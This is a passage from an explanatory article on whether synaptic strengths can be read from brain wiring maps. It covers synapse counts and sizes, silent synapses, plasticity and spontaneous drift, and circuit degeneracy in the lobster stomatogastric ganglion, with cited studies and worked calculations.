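The evidence for using synapse counts is stronger in flies. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, measured 540 synaptic contacts in electron microscope images of a fly larva. The contacts came from 80 connections in the systems for smell and touch, some excitatory and some inhibitory. The number of contacts in a connection accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their total area, and each contact added about 0.014 square micrometres. Knowing which type of neuron made the connection hardly improved the prediction.

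Part of this close fit comes from adding up many contacts. Single contacts of the same type varied in area by roughly a factor of ten, but these differences tend to average out in a total. If the areas vary independently, the relative error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of contacts, so it is five times smaller for 25 contacts than for one. In that case, the count predicts total area well for connections with many contacts but poorly for those with one or two.

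Barnes and colleagues did not record the strength of any of the 80 connections. They rely on other studies to relate area to strength, including one of mouse cortex, where most excitatory synapses have a single receiving partner. In the fly, one release site typically faces several receiving neurons. Their study therefore makes the constant used in fly simulations more plausible but doesn't test it.

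### Share of a neuron's input

Some modellers divide the number of synapses one neuron makes on another by the total number the receiving neuron gets. If neuron 1 makes 10 of the 100 synapses on neuron 2, its share is 10 percent.

One reason to prefer shares is that neurons grow. Barnes and colleagues cite work showing that the number of synapses per connection in a fly larva increases about fivefold between its first and third stages, while each partner's share and the behaviour the circuit controls stay the same. In the example, 10 synapses out of 100 become 50 out of 500. A bigger neuron has more membrane and usually needs more current to change its voltage by the same amount, so having five times as many synapses does not necessarily make the connection five times as strong.

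Shares are also more useful than counts when a map leaves out most of the synapses, as the 2026 map of a female fly does. If the missing synapses are spread evenly, every count is far too low but the shares are roughly right, except for small connections that the map may have missed entirely.

But a share only compares the inputs to one neuron with each other. It doesn't give a voltage, so it can't show whether a 10 percent share is enough to make the neuron spike. And if one partner makes a few large synapses while another makes many small ones, the shares will misrepresent even their relative strengths.

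### The size of a synapse

Researchers can estimate the strength of a connection more closely by measuring its synapses as well as counting them. In electron microscope images, the receiving side of a synapse has a dark patch called the postsynaptic density, where the receptors are concentrated. It lies opposite the active zone and usually has about the same area.

There are good biological reasons to expect larger synapses to be stronger. A larger postsynaptic density tends to hold more receptors, which should raise $q$. A larger active zone has room for more docked vesicles, which touch the membrane and can release their transmitter at once, and this should raise $n$ or $p$. Synapses also differ enough in size for this to matter. *Illuminating Relationships Between the Pre- and Post-synapse* reports that the area of the postsynaptic density varies about 70-fold in the hippocampus, a region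 important for memory.

The most direct test is by Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*. They recorded the strength of connections between pyramidal cells in mouse cortex and then found and measured the synapses responsible. An account from the University of Zurich, *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, explains the procedure:

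1. The team put glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons in a slice, made one neuron fire and recorded the response in the other.
2. Through the electrodes, they filled both cells with dye.
3. Under a light microscope, they traced the branches of the two cells and marked every place where the axon of the first touched the second.
4. They examined those places with an electron microscope to find out which were real synapses, and measured them.
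5. They compared the sizes of the synapses with the responses they had recorded.

The relationship was linear, so a synapse twice as large was on average about twice as strong. Earlier studies of connected pairs had usually not compared size with strength. Koestinger, Martin and Rusch (2017) point out in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* that the dye Markram and colleagues used hid the postsynaptic densities, so synapse size may have caused some of the variation in strength that Markram's group attributed to release probability.

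Holler and colleagues also estimated that each synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average. The traditional view was that a cortical synapse releases at most one packet per spike. If larger synapses have more sites, measuring their size would show differences in $n$ that counting synapses misses.

This is the best evidence that anatomy can supply weights, at least for one kind of excitatory connection in one region of the mouse brain. But a copy also depends on how far individual synapses deviate from the average relationship. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), including Gregor Schuhknecht, who led the 2021 study, write in their proposal *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that synapse size and cell type together predict a "substantial fraction" of the variation in response for some classes of connection, but that synapses that look alike can behave differently.

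A modeller who estimates synaptic strength from size has to measure every synapse. In cat visual cortex, Koestinger and colleagues examined 18 cases in which an axon made two synapses on the same dendrite and found no clear relation between the two synapses' sizes. In many of these cases, measuring one synapse and doubling its size would have given the wrong total.

Some measures of a synapse's size indicate its strength better than others. In *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses using an ultrastructural measurement*, Branco, Marra and Staras (2010) measured release probability at single synapses between rat neurons grown in a dish. They made the neurons spike 30 times in a dye that vesicles absorb as they re-form after releasing their transmitter. They treated the dye so that it looked dark under an electron microscope, and counted the dark vesicles at each synapse.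 A synapse with 18 of them, for example, had a release probability of 18/30, or 0.6.

Among 20 synapses, the median release probability $p$ was 0.37. It rose with the number of docked vesicles (a correlation of 0.54), but this accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in $p$. Release probability was unrelated to the total number of vesicles (−0.16), probably because many are held in reserve. In a separate test, the fraction of vesicles that took part in release and recycling ranged from about 20 to 70 percent.

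The total area of contact between two cells can also be a poor guide to the strength of their connection. *Selective targeting of unipolar brush cell subtypes by cerebellar mossy fibers* describes six recordings from cells in the cerebellum whose dendrites end in a large brush. The fast response to an incoming axon did not increase with the area where the axon touched the brush. The sample was small, and the light microscope could not distinguish the sites that release transmitter from the rest of the contact. Even so, this kind of synapse may need a different conversion from anatomy to strength than synapses in the cortex do.

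Even if size predicted mean strength perfectly, it would not show how a connection produces that mean. Connections A and C have equal means, but one often fails and the other runs out of packets during a burst. To tell them apart, a modeller would need separate anatomical signs of $p$ and $q$, and docked vesicles are so far only a rough sign of $p$.

### Silent synapses

Some synapses have almost no effect on a resting neuron, whatever their size. Most fast excitation in the cortex depends on AMPA receptors, which let charge into the cell as soon as the transmitter glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but magnesium blocks them until something else has raised the cell's voltage. A synapse with NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors is called silent, because a spike that arrives while the receiving cell is at rest produces no response.

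*Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex* describes a 2022 study in which Vardalaki and colleagues found silent synapses in the visual cortex of adults. Neuroscientists had associated such synapses mainly with young brains. The synapses were on filopodia, thin protrusions from dendrites that lack the round head of an ordinary spine. The filopodia had NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors, and electrical recordings confirmed that the synapses were silent. When the researchers paired spikes in a pattern that induces plasticity, the synapses began to respond.

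*Learning with filopodia and spines* reports that filopodia make up as many as 30 percent of the protrusions on dendrites, and that some started to look like spines within minutes of becoming stronger. If 30 percent is typical, counting them all as working synapses would overstate many connections, but leaving them out of a map would omit places where the animal could quickly form new working connections.

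*Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* found far fewer filopodia in electron microscope images of mouse visual cortex. The mice had 0.075 filopodia per micrometre of dendrite at 14 days old and 0.005 at 105 days, when there was less than one for every hundred synapses. But this study counted a protrusion as a filopodium only if it had no postsynaptic structure, which would exclude any with a recognisable synapse, so the two results may not describe the same set of protrusions. The disagreement matters for copying a brain because standard electron microscopy doesn't show which receptors a synapse has.

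### Reading strength from molecules

Missing receptors are one of the problems that Kording and colleagues want to solve. They propose a "compiler", a machine-learning system that would turn detailed images of brain tissue, with important molecules labelled, into the numbers needed for a simulation. For each synapse, it would give a range of likely strengths, along with the synapse's timing, randomness and short-term changes. It would also give likely ranges for the electrical properties of each stretch of dendrite.

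The images could come from expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed tissue in a gel and swell it until a light microscope can resolve details that were too small before. Dyes and antibodies can then mark particular proteins, such as AMPA receptors. By the proposal's rough estimates, a dollar bought about a billion volume elements of such images in 2015 and about 100 billion in 2024.

To learn the translation, the compiler would need examples in which scientists had recorded from a piece of tissue and then imaged it. Holler and colleagues did this for one type of connection, without molecular labels. The compiler would probably need such examples for hundreds of classes of synapse, in different states and under different drugs or other interventions. Recording is slow, but Kording and colleagues argue that it only has to cover each kind of component, not every circuit someone later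 wants to simulate. A trained compiler could then work from images alone.

They also suggest tests that the idea could fail. The compiler would have to predict the responses of synapses, cells and circuits that were not in its training data, including their reactions to new drugs. They would start with the retina, because its cell types are well known and experimenters can control the light that enters it and record its output spikes. If the method doesn't work there, they write, the programme fails. They would also use the worm to test whether molecular labels improve predictions over those made from its connectome alone.

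So far this is only a proposal. Its supporting evidence comes from separate studies that each cover part of the task, and the proposal itself states that the training data do not exist. Its appendix adds that a receptor can be present but not working, and that a receptor's effect can depend on small chemical changes that current antibodies may not detect or that may disappear after death. More training data will not help the compiler distinguish two synapses that differ only in something the images cannot capture.

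### Recording the strengths directly

Researchers could skip anatomy and record every strength, but this is hard on a large scale. Barnes and colleagues give three reasons: the number of possible pairs grows too fast, a dissected brain survives only long enough for a few trials, and weak connections are easy to miss. Even the small brain of a fly larva has about nine million ordered pairs of neurons. A wiring map would shorten the list to the pairs that share a synapse, but an experimenter would still have to reach all those cells with electrodes.

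In 2021, Donhee Ham and Hongkun Park of Harvard University, with Sungwoo Hwang and Kinam Kim of Samsung, proposed doing the recording with chips. *Neuromorphic electronics based on copying and pasting the brain*, published in *Nature Electronics*, describes two steps. To copy a network, engineers would record from many neurons at once with a dense array of tiny electrodes, including the small voltage changes that synapses cause. Software would then work out which neurons affect which and how strongly. To paste the network, engineers would store each strength in a memory cell on another chip by setting how easily current flows through that cell.

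The copying step has some experimental support. In 2020, a team that included Ham and Park reported using an array of 4,096 electrodes to record from inside more than 1,700 rat neurons for 19 minutes and map over 300 connections between them. But these neurons grew on the surface of a chip, whereas a brain is a solid block of tissue, and a flat array can't reach most of its cells. The 2021 paper proposed the pasting step but did not report a chip carrying the connections of a real brain.

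A recording of this kind would measure the combined effect of $n$, $p$ and $q$ without inferring it from size, and a silent synapse would correctly register as having no effect. But a memory cell that holds one fixed value stores only the connection's strength during the recording. To reproduce depression and facilitation, the chip would need extra circuits and further measurements for every connection. It would also have no record of the silent synapses that the animal could later have used.

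## Why the same wiring carries different strengths

If neurons with the same place in the wiring always had equally strong connections, nobody would have to record or estimate synaptic strengths. Researchers can check this by measuring how much synapses differ where the wiring is the same or nearly the same.

Two networks have the same wiring if you can pair their neurons one to one so that one neuron makes a synapse on another exactly when their counterparts are connected in the same direction. With the neurons in matching order, the two matrices of synapse counts have zeros in the same places. The three-neuron network with counts of 12, 3 and 7 has the same wiring as one with counts of 5, 9 and 1 in those positions. A stricter definition would also require the counts to match. Looser, statistical definitions include those that Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023) derive for the left and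 right halves of an insect's brain in *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*.

Even animals with the same genes don't have exactly the same wiring. But within one brain, two synapses can share the same sending neuron and the same receiving neuron.

### Two synapses with the same partners

An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses are so close together that they undergo almost the same spikes and voltage changes. If wiring and past activity together determined a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong.

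Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of rat hippocampus. They found ten in a block measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and added seven from two other rats. As their measure of size, and so indirectly of strength, they used the volume of the spine head. (A spine is a small protrusion from a dendrite, and most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus are on spines.)

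For each pair they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, so the volumes in the median pair differed by 12 to 17 percent, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. When one axon made synapses on two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39, and the sizes matched no better than those of randomly chosen synapses.

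Across the whole block, the largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues used the difference within pairs to estimate how many distinct sizes fit into that range. They treated the difference as noise and spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69 percent of the time. Each size is then about 17 percent larger than the one below it, and the number of sizes is

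$$N = \frac{\log 60}{\log 1.17} \approx 26$$

Specifying which of 26 sizes a synapse has takes about 4.7 bits of information, since $2^{4.7} \approx 26$, but a wiring map has the same entry for all 26.

The estimate depends on only 17 pairs, and a different method gives a lower one. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or between 4 and 10 sizes, for various mammals and brain regions. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, it reports about 7 sizes.

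Researchers also disagree about how well the 17 pairs match. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, state that the spine volumes in these pairs differed by a factor of about two on average. A few badly matched pairs affect an average more than a median, so both figures could be right. But then the less similar half of the pairs would have to differ almost threefold on average, which hardly fits Bartol's description of the pairs as "nearly identical".

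In the cortex the match is looser. Dvorkin and Ziv found 124 pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite in a published map of a small piece of mouse cortex. The correlation between the sizes in a pair was 0.23, so the size of one synapse accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, found a stronger correlation by studying only one type of cell. They mapped 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 of mouse visual cortex, and 160 of these had exactly two synapses. The two synapses were often on different branches, a median of 46.5 micrometres apart. The correlation between their spine volumes was 0.42.

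The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a small or a large state, and its size varies around what is typical for that state. A typical large synapse has about four times the volume of a typical small one. Both synapses were small in 49 percent of the pairs, both were large in 33 percent, and 18 percent had one of each. If the states were independent, about half of the pairs would have been mixed. The synapses in a pair therefore largely shared a state, but not the variation around it. In the fitted model, two synapses in the same state still differ in volume by a median factor of 1.6 or 1.7.

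Dorkenwald and colleagues leave open whether synapses have a two-position molecular switch or the model is just a convenient description. The two states disappeared when they included all the excitatory synapses on these cells, many from axons of unknown origin. They suspect that mixing several types of sending cell hides the pattern.

The synapses in a pair have the same history as well as the same partners, so their similarity is not evidence that wiring fixes strength. In Bartol's sample, some pairs consisted of two tiny synapses and others of two huge ones, although the wiring was the same in each case. Neither the wiring nor the spikes of the two cells can easily account for the differences within pairs.

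### Two sides of a fly, and two flies

Most neurons in a fly's brain have a counterpart on the other side, so the brain contains two versions of most circuits. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024), Schlegel and colleagues compared the two sides of the FlyWire map with each other and with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half the brain of a different female. They grouped neurons into types and counted all the synapses from one type to another.

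The wiring itself differed between flies and between the two sides of one brain. About 60 percent of the connections between cell types on one side of the FlyWire brain also existed on the other side, and 53 percent of those in the hemibrain also existed in the FlyWire brain. Most of the missing connections were weak. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 percent chance of existing on a given side of the FlyWire brain. Connections with more than ten synapses were present over 90 percent of the time, and they contained about 79 percent of all synapses.

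Connections that did exist in both places often had different counts. The table shows what happened to connections with 30 synapses.

| Compared with | Average count | Lowest quarter | Lowest 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side of the same fly | 31 | 21 or fewer | 1 to 8 |
| Another fly | 29 | Fewer than 13 | 1 or 2 |

The averages are close to 30, so each connection has a typical value. But if someone built a copy of one fly using counts from another, a quarter of these connections would have more than twice as many synapses as they should.

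Some of the variation comes from errors in the maps. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of missed and falsely detected synapses, and found that about 65 percent of the variation between the two sides of the brain fell within the range that such errors could produce. They advise against treating differences of 30 percent or less as meaningful. Other differences are too large for these errors to explain. On the right side of the FlyWire brain, a neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from a partner neuron, but the corresponding connection is absent on the left side and in the other fly.

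In the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, even the number of neurons varies. The FlyWire fly has 2,597 Kenyon cells, the main type, on the right and 2,580 on the left, but the hemibrain has only 1,917. The neurons of these two brains therefore can't be paired one to one, so their wiring can't be exactly the same. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* notes that earlier studies found some connections in this region to be nearly random, although later work found some order in them.

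These comparisons count synapses but don't measure their strengths. Pooling the neurons of each type also hides any differences between individual cells. The strengths could vary more than the counts, or less if larger synapses make up for missing ones.

### Worms with the same genes

The flies in that comparison had different genes. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* by mapping the brains of eight genetically identical worms raised on the same food at the same temperature. The worms ranged in age from newly hatched to adult.

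Witvliet and colleagues sorted the connections into three groups. In the adult brain, about 43 percent were stable, meaning they existed from birth and kept their relative strength. About 14 percent grew stronger or weaker with age in the same way in every worm. The remaining 43 percent were variable, meaning they were missing from some worms and followed no consistent trend.

The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses in adults, compared with 6.6 for stable ones, and they contained only 16 percent of all synapses. They were most common among the outputs of neurons that release modulatory chemicals and least common from motor neurons to muscles. Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the study provides little information about how much adults of the same age vary. Still, it is strong evidence that the same genes and living conditions do not give two worms the same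 wiring.

### Chance in development

The worms had such similar genes and surroundings that many of the differences between them probably arose by chance. From birth, their nerve fibres had largely the same shapes and positions and touched in largely the same places. Most of the variable connections formed at these existing contacts, so chance affected which contacts became synapses more than where the fibres grew. Contacts with a larger area were more likely to become new connections.

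In flies, axons occasionally take an unusual route. Schlegel and colleagues describe a bundle that follows the usual path in the right half of the brain but, in the left half, loops around the other side of the mushroom body. The axons still reach the correct targets. Such detours affected only 0.4 percent of the neurons in the central brain, but they show that development can produce the same wiring in more than one way.

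### Activity-dependent plasticity

Once a synapse exists, activity can change its strength. At an excitatory synapse on a spine, a common form of this process goes roughly as follows:

1. A spike arrives, and the synapse releases glutamate while the receiving cell is active enough to unblock its NMDA receptors.
2. Calcium enters the spine through these receptors.
3. The calcium activates enzymes. One of them, CaMKII, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.
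4. The enzymes trigger changes in the receptors and in the spine's internal skeleton. The synapse grows or shrinks, depending largely on the order and timing of the spikes in the two cells.

Two animals could start with the same wiring and the same connection strengths, but if a pair of neurons often fires together in one animal and rarely in the other, the strength of that pair's connection will come to differ between the animals.

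It may seem surprising that this process could ever give two synapses nearly the same size, since each one releases transmitter at random. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over. With a release probability of $p$, the number of spikes needed to bring the coefficient of variation down to $CV$ is

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p \times CV^2}$$

For a coefficient of 0.083 and a release probability of 0.5, this gives about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes at one spike per second. For a release probability of 0.1, it gives about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes. These are minimum times, because the formula ignores every other source of randomness, but they fall within the period over which CaMKII adds up calcium.

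The evidence that activity sets the size of synapses in living animals is mixed. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to images tend to have more and larger synapses between them. One would expect this if neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. But Benjamin Scholl and colleagues at the Max Planck Florida Institute found no correlation between the size of individual synapses in visual cortex and how similar their responses were to the receiving neuron's, according to Neuroscience News' *New Approach Reveals Structure and Function of Individual Synapses*.

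### Homeostatic scaling

This kind of plasticity could run out of control, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving cell fire more, which can strengthen the synapse further. Neurons counteract this through homeostatic plasticity. A neuron that has been too quiet for a long time strengthens its excitatory inputs, and one that has been too active weakens them.

In the simplest version, called scaling, the neuron multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. Inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 millivolts might become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The relative strengths stay the same, but the neuron now needs fewer active inputs to fire. Two neurons with the same wiring and relative strengths can therefore behave differently if one has been through a quieter period.

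Dvorkin and Ziv saw this kind of general strengthening when they added tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from spiking, to rat neurons growing in a dish. Excitatory synapses grew throughout the network, regardless of which axon they belonged to.

Learning and homeostasis may act on different parts of the same synapse. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports two types of transmission site within single synapses. If this is right, two synapses could reach the same total strength through different combinations of the two processes.

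### Spontaneous change

Synapses also change spontaneously. A synapse is an assembly of proteins that constantly leave and get replaced, so the amount of each protein fluctuates. Noam Ziv's group at the Technion in Israel has followed these fluctuations by attaching a fluorescent tag to PSD-95, a protein that helps hold receptors in place. A brighter spot indicates a larger synapse.

Dvorkin and Ziv estimated how much of the change in a synapse's size comes from its activity. They photographed synapses in networks of rat neurons every 30 to 60 minutes for two days. Over that time, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37 percent of its mean size. With spiking blocked, the figure fell to about 23 percent, so much of the change did not require spikes.

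They then compared two synapses from the same axon on the same dendrite. If activity caused all the changes, the two should grow and shrink together. The correlation between their changes was only 0.34, while for synapses from different axons it was as low as 0.06. To find out how high a correlation their equipment could detect, Dvorkin and Ziv made all the spots brighten and fade together by varying the laser. Measurement noise reduced the correlation even then to 0.78. The share of change due to a synapse's specific history of activity is then

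$$\frac{0.34 - 0.06}{0.78} \approx 0.36$$

By the same reasoning, $0.06/0.78$, or about 8 percent, came from processes that affected the whole receiving cell, and the remaining 56 percent arose independently at each synapse. Dvorkin and Ziv round the three shares to 40, 10 and 50 percent.

The calculation assumes that two synapses from one axon have the same history. If one releases transmitter more often than the other, some of the supposedly spontaneous change could be a response to activity. Dvorkin and Ziv reply that synapses keep changing even when there is no activity. A bigger uncertainty is whether the shares would be the same in a living brain, where chemicals such as dopamine influence when synapses change. Spontaneous change also occurs in living brains. Dvorkin and Ziv cite a study of mice in which the postsynaptic densities of cortical synapses changed in size by 44 percent on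 average, even though the mice stayed in their home cages.

Rubinski and Ziv (2015), in *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses*, followed individual inhibitory synapses for days and found that these also changed considerably in size, while the overall spread of sizes stayed the same.

### How far synapses would drift

Small random changes add up. Suppose that each day, a synapse is equally likely to grow or shrink by a factor of 1.2. Growth and shrinkage partly cancel, so after $n$ days the typical change (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of $1.2^{\sqrt{n}}$. After 30 days this is $1.2^{5.5}$, or about 2.7. Roughly a third of synapses would have changed by more than that.

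If nothing opposed this drift, the typical factor would be 33 after a year, and the spread of synapse sizes in the brain would keep growing. But *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* reports that the spread stays within narrow limits even though most individual synapses change considerably. Large synapses tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow.

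Statman, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, explain this with a simple rule:

$$x_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the size of a synapse at time $t$. Each step multiplies the size by a random number $\varepsilon_t$ and then adds a random amount $\eta_t$. In cultured rat neurons, with steps of half an hour, the average of $\varepsilon$ was 0.9923. If the average synapse size is 1, the average of $\eta$ has to be 0.0077 for the average size to stay constant.

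Large synapses shrink under this rule because they lose in proportion to their size but gain the same amount as any other synapse. A synapse of size 3 loses about 0.023 per step and gains about 0.008. A synapse of size 0.5 loses about 0.004 and also gains 0.008, so it grows. A natural reading is that proteins leave a synapse in proportion to how many it has and arrive at a steady rate. Statman and colleagues caution, however, that the two terms sum up many processes and need not correspond to particular molecular events.

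The pull towards the average looks tiny, but it compounds to $0.9923^{48} \approx 0.69$ in a day, which means that on average a synapse loses 31 percent of its distance from the mean. Adding a pull of this size to the example of 20 percent daily changes stops the drift within about a week. (For simplicity, the pull in the table acts on the logarithm of size, and the synapse starts at the average.)

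| Days | Typical change with no pull | Typical change with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 7 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 30 | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 365 | 33-fold | 1.3-fold |

Real synapses differ by much more than a factor of 1.3, so the example leaves out something important, such as larger random changes or the effects of learning.

The pull moves every synapse towards the same average size, which keeps the population stable but doesn't return a synapse to its earlier size. At the rate Statman and colleagues measured, a synapse three times the average size would shrink on average to 2.4 times after a day and 1.15 times after a week. A memory that depended on that synapse's size would fade just as quickly.

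Since animals remember things for much longer than a week, something else must preserve the relevant strengths or make their exact values unimportant. Synapses may change more slowly in a living brain, or repeated activity may restore the ones that matter. Dvorkin and Ziv suggest that fluctuations may average out across the several synapses of a connection, or across the very large number involved in a memory. Another possibility is that synapses really do switch between the two states that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe. Random changes would then move each synapse around the typical size for its state, and the state itself could last. Statman and colleagues could not have detected this, because their estimate assumes that the same averages apply to all synapses.

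### Whether wiring reflects past strengths

The strength of a synapse can also affect the wiring. A synapse that weakens enough may disappear, and new synapses form. Someone who thinks a brain can be copied from its wiring could argue that the synapses present when it is scanned are the ones that stayed strong enough to survive, so the wiring already contains information about strength.

Eltokhi, Santuy and colleagues (2020) note in *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* that larger synapses survive longer than smaller ones, whatever their activity. Synapses are also more likely to be large when a connection has more of them. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated that 20 percent of synapses were in the large state when a connection had one synapse, 34 percent when it had two and 48 percent when it had three.

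Those figures can be used to calculate how well the number of synapses in a connection predicts their size. Overall, about 23 percent of the synapses were large. In connections with three synapses, the chance that any one of them is large rises to 48 percent. But 89 percent of the connections had only one synapse, and for those the chance is 20 percent, close to the overall figure. Across all the connections with up to three synapses, the count accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in whether a synapse is large. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some of these neurons probably had further synapses outside the mapped block. The wiring without the counts would predict the size of these synapses even less well, because it has the same entry for every connection.

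A stronger version of the argument is that the wiring can hold more information than the strengths do. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* compares the two by counting the options for each. If a synapse can have one of 26 strengths, its strength holds at most 4.7 bits. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 cells, the choice of cell holds up to 10 bits. A map of the wiring might therefore capture a large part of what a brain has learned, but the strengths would still be missing from it.

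A synapse's strength and its survival are also only loosely related. Dvorkin and Ziv cite a study of living mice in which spines formed and disappeared at almost the same rate when drugs blocked NMDA receptors and calcium channels, which activity-dependent plasticity relies on. Many synapses therefore seem to come and go for reasons unrelated to what the animal has learned. Disappearance is even less informative in worms, where Witvliet and colleagues found that connections rarely disappear. A connection loses influence mainly because others gain synapses, which changes the synapse counts but not the wiring.

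Even a theory designed to recover memories from a wiring map requires the strengths of the connections as well. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* analyses when someone could work out the patterns stored in a simple model network from a noisy version of its connections. For real brains, it proposes estimating connection strengths from the volumes of dendritic spines.

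## Whether wiring determines a network's activity

Even small differences in synaptic strength can matter a great deal when neurons form a loop.

Suppose two neurons excite each other with the same weight $w$ and receive no other input. In the activity equation, let the response be linear, so that $f$ passes its input on unchanged up to a ceiling of 100 spikes per second, and let $b$ be zero. If both neurons fire at the same rate $x$, then below the ceiling each of them follows

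$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wx = (w-1)x$$

If both weights are 0.8, each neuron gets back less activity than it loses, so the firing dies away. If both are 1.1, each gets back more, and the firing grows until the neurons saturate. The table shows the rates when $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds and a brief stimulus has started both neurons at 10 spikes per second.

| Time after the stimulus | Rate with both weights at 0.8 | Rate with both weights at 1.1 |
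|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 | 10 |
| 50 ms | 3.7 | 16 |
| 100 ms | 1.4 | 27 |
| 200 ms | 0.2 | 74 |
| 400 ms | less than 0.01 | 100 |

Both columns have the same wiring and could have the same synapse counts. Their weights differ by less than 40 percent, which is less than the typical difference Dorkenwald and colleagues found between the volumes of two synapses with the same partners.

If the two weights are unequal, activity dies away when their product is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Weights of 0.4 and 1.6 have the same product as 0.8 and 0.8, so activity fades at the same speed in both cases. Measuring only one weight is therefore not enough to tell whether the loop is stable.

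Large models can be just as sensitive. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (2015), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues simulated all the visual areas of macaque cortex. At first, the excitatory neurons in layers 5 and 6 of most areas were almost silent, which is unrealistic. But when they increased the outside input to these neurons by just a few percent, the whole model jumped to impossibly high firing rates.

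Schuecker and colleagues traced the jump to loops between excitatory populations. With spiking neurons, such a loop can have two stable states, one with low activity and one with high, and it settles into one or the other depending on where it starts. In that case the wiring, weights and input together don't determine the activity.

To repair the model, the researchers looked for small changes to its connectivity, within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, that would keep every population active without letting firing rates grow out of control. These loose requirements were enough to produce realistic activity in each layer and area. The anatomical data did not determine the network's activity, but some very basic knowledge about that activity helped to correct the model's wiring.

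### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The loop with weights of 0.8 and 0.8 and the loop with weights of 0.4 and 1.6 are a small example of degeneracy, in which different combinations of neuron and synapse properties produce the same activity. In the best-known study of degeneracy, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a circuit from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters.

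The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, about once every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. The pacemaker group bursts without any input and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, both rebound and fire bursts. LP normally rebounds sooner, so the order is pacemaker, LP, PY.

Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron and connected the three neurons with seven inhibitory synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how many ion channels of each type they had. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from zero up to a strength that almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage. The team simulated every combination:

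$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

A circuit passed the strict test if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, were within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Result | Circuits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Three bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features in the lobster range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

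The circuits that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak. In a much stricter test, the team picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that differed from it by less than 10 percent on every feature. Most synapses in these circuits still covered the full range of strengths.

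The same simulations show that knowing every synaptic strength isn't enough to predict a circuit's activity. Prinz and colleagues describe five circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. One produced a rhythm with the neurons firing in the right order, while in another the LP neuron fired steadily and the other two were silent.

The percentages depend on which values the team tried, so they don't show how likely a real circuit is to work. The successful circuits also differ in wiring, because a synapse with a strength of zero is a missing synapse. Only 4.8 million of the 20.25 million circuits have all seven synapses. Prinz and colleagues warn that some synapses that seem unnecessary in the model may be needed in the animal, where they can keep the rhythm regular even if the separate neurons are chaotic.

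Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models is a good way to learn how real circuits are built. A search can show that very different circuits would work, but not that lobsters have them. But where most of the successful models had similar synaptic strengths, experiments tend to find the same. In real animals the synapse from LP to PY is weak and the one from PY to LP is relatively strong, as in most of the successful models.

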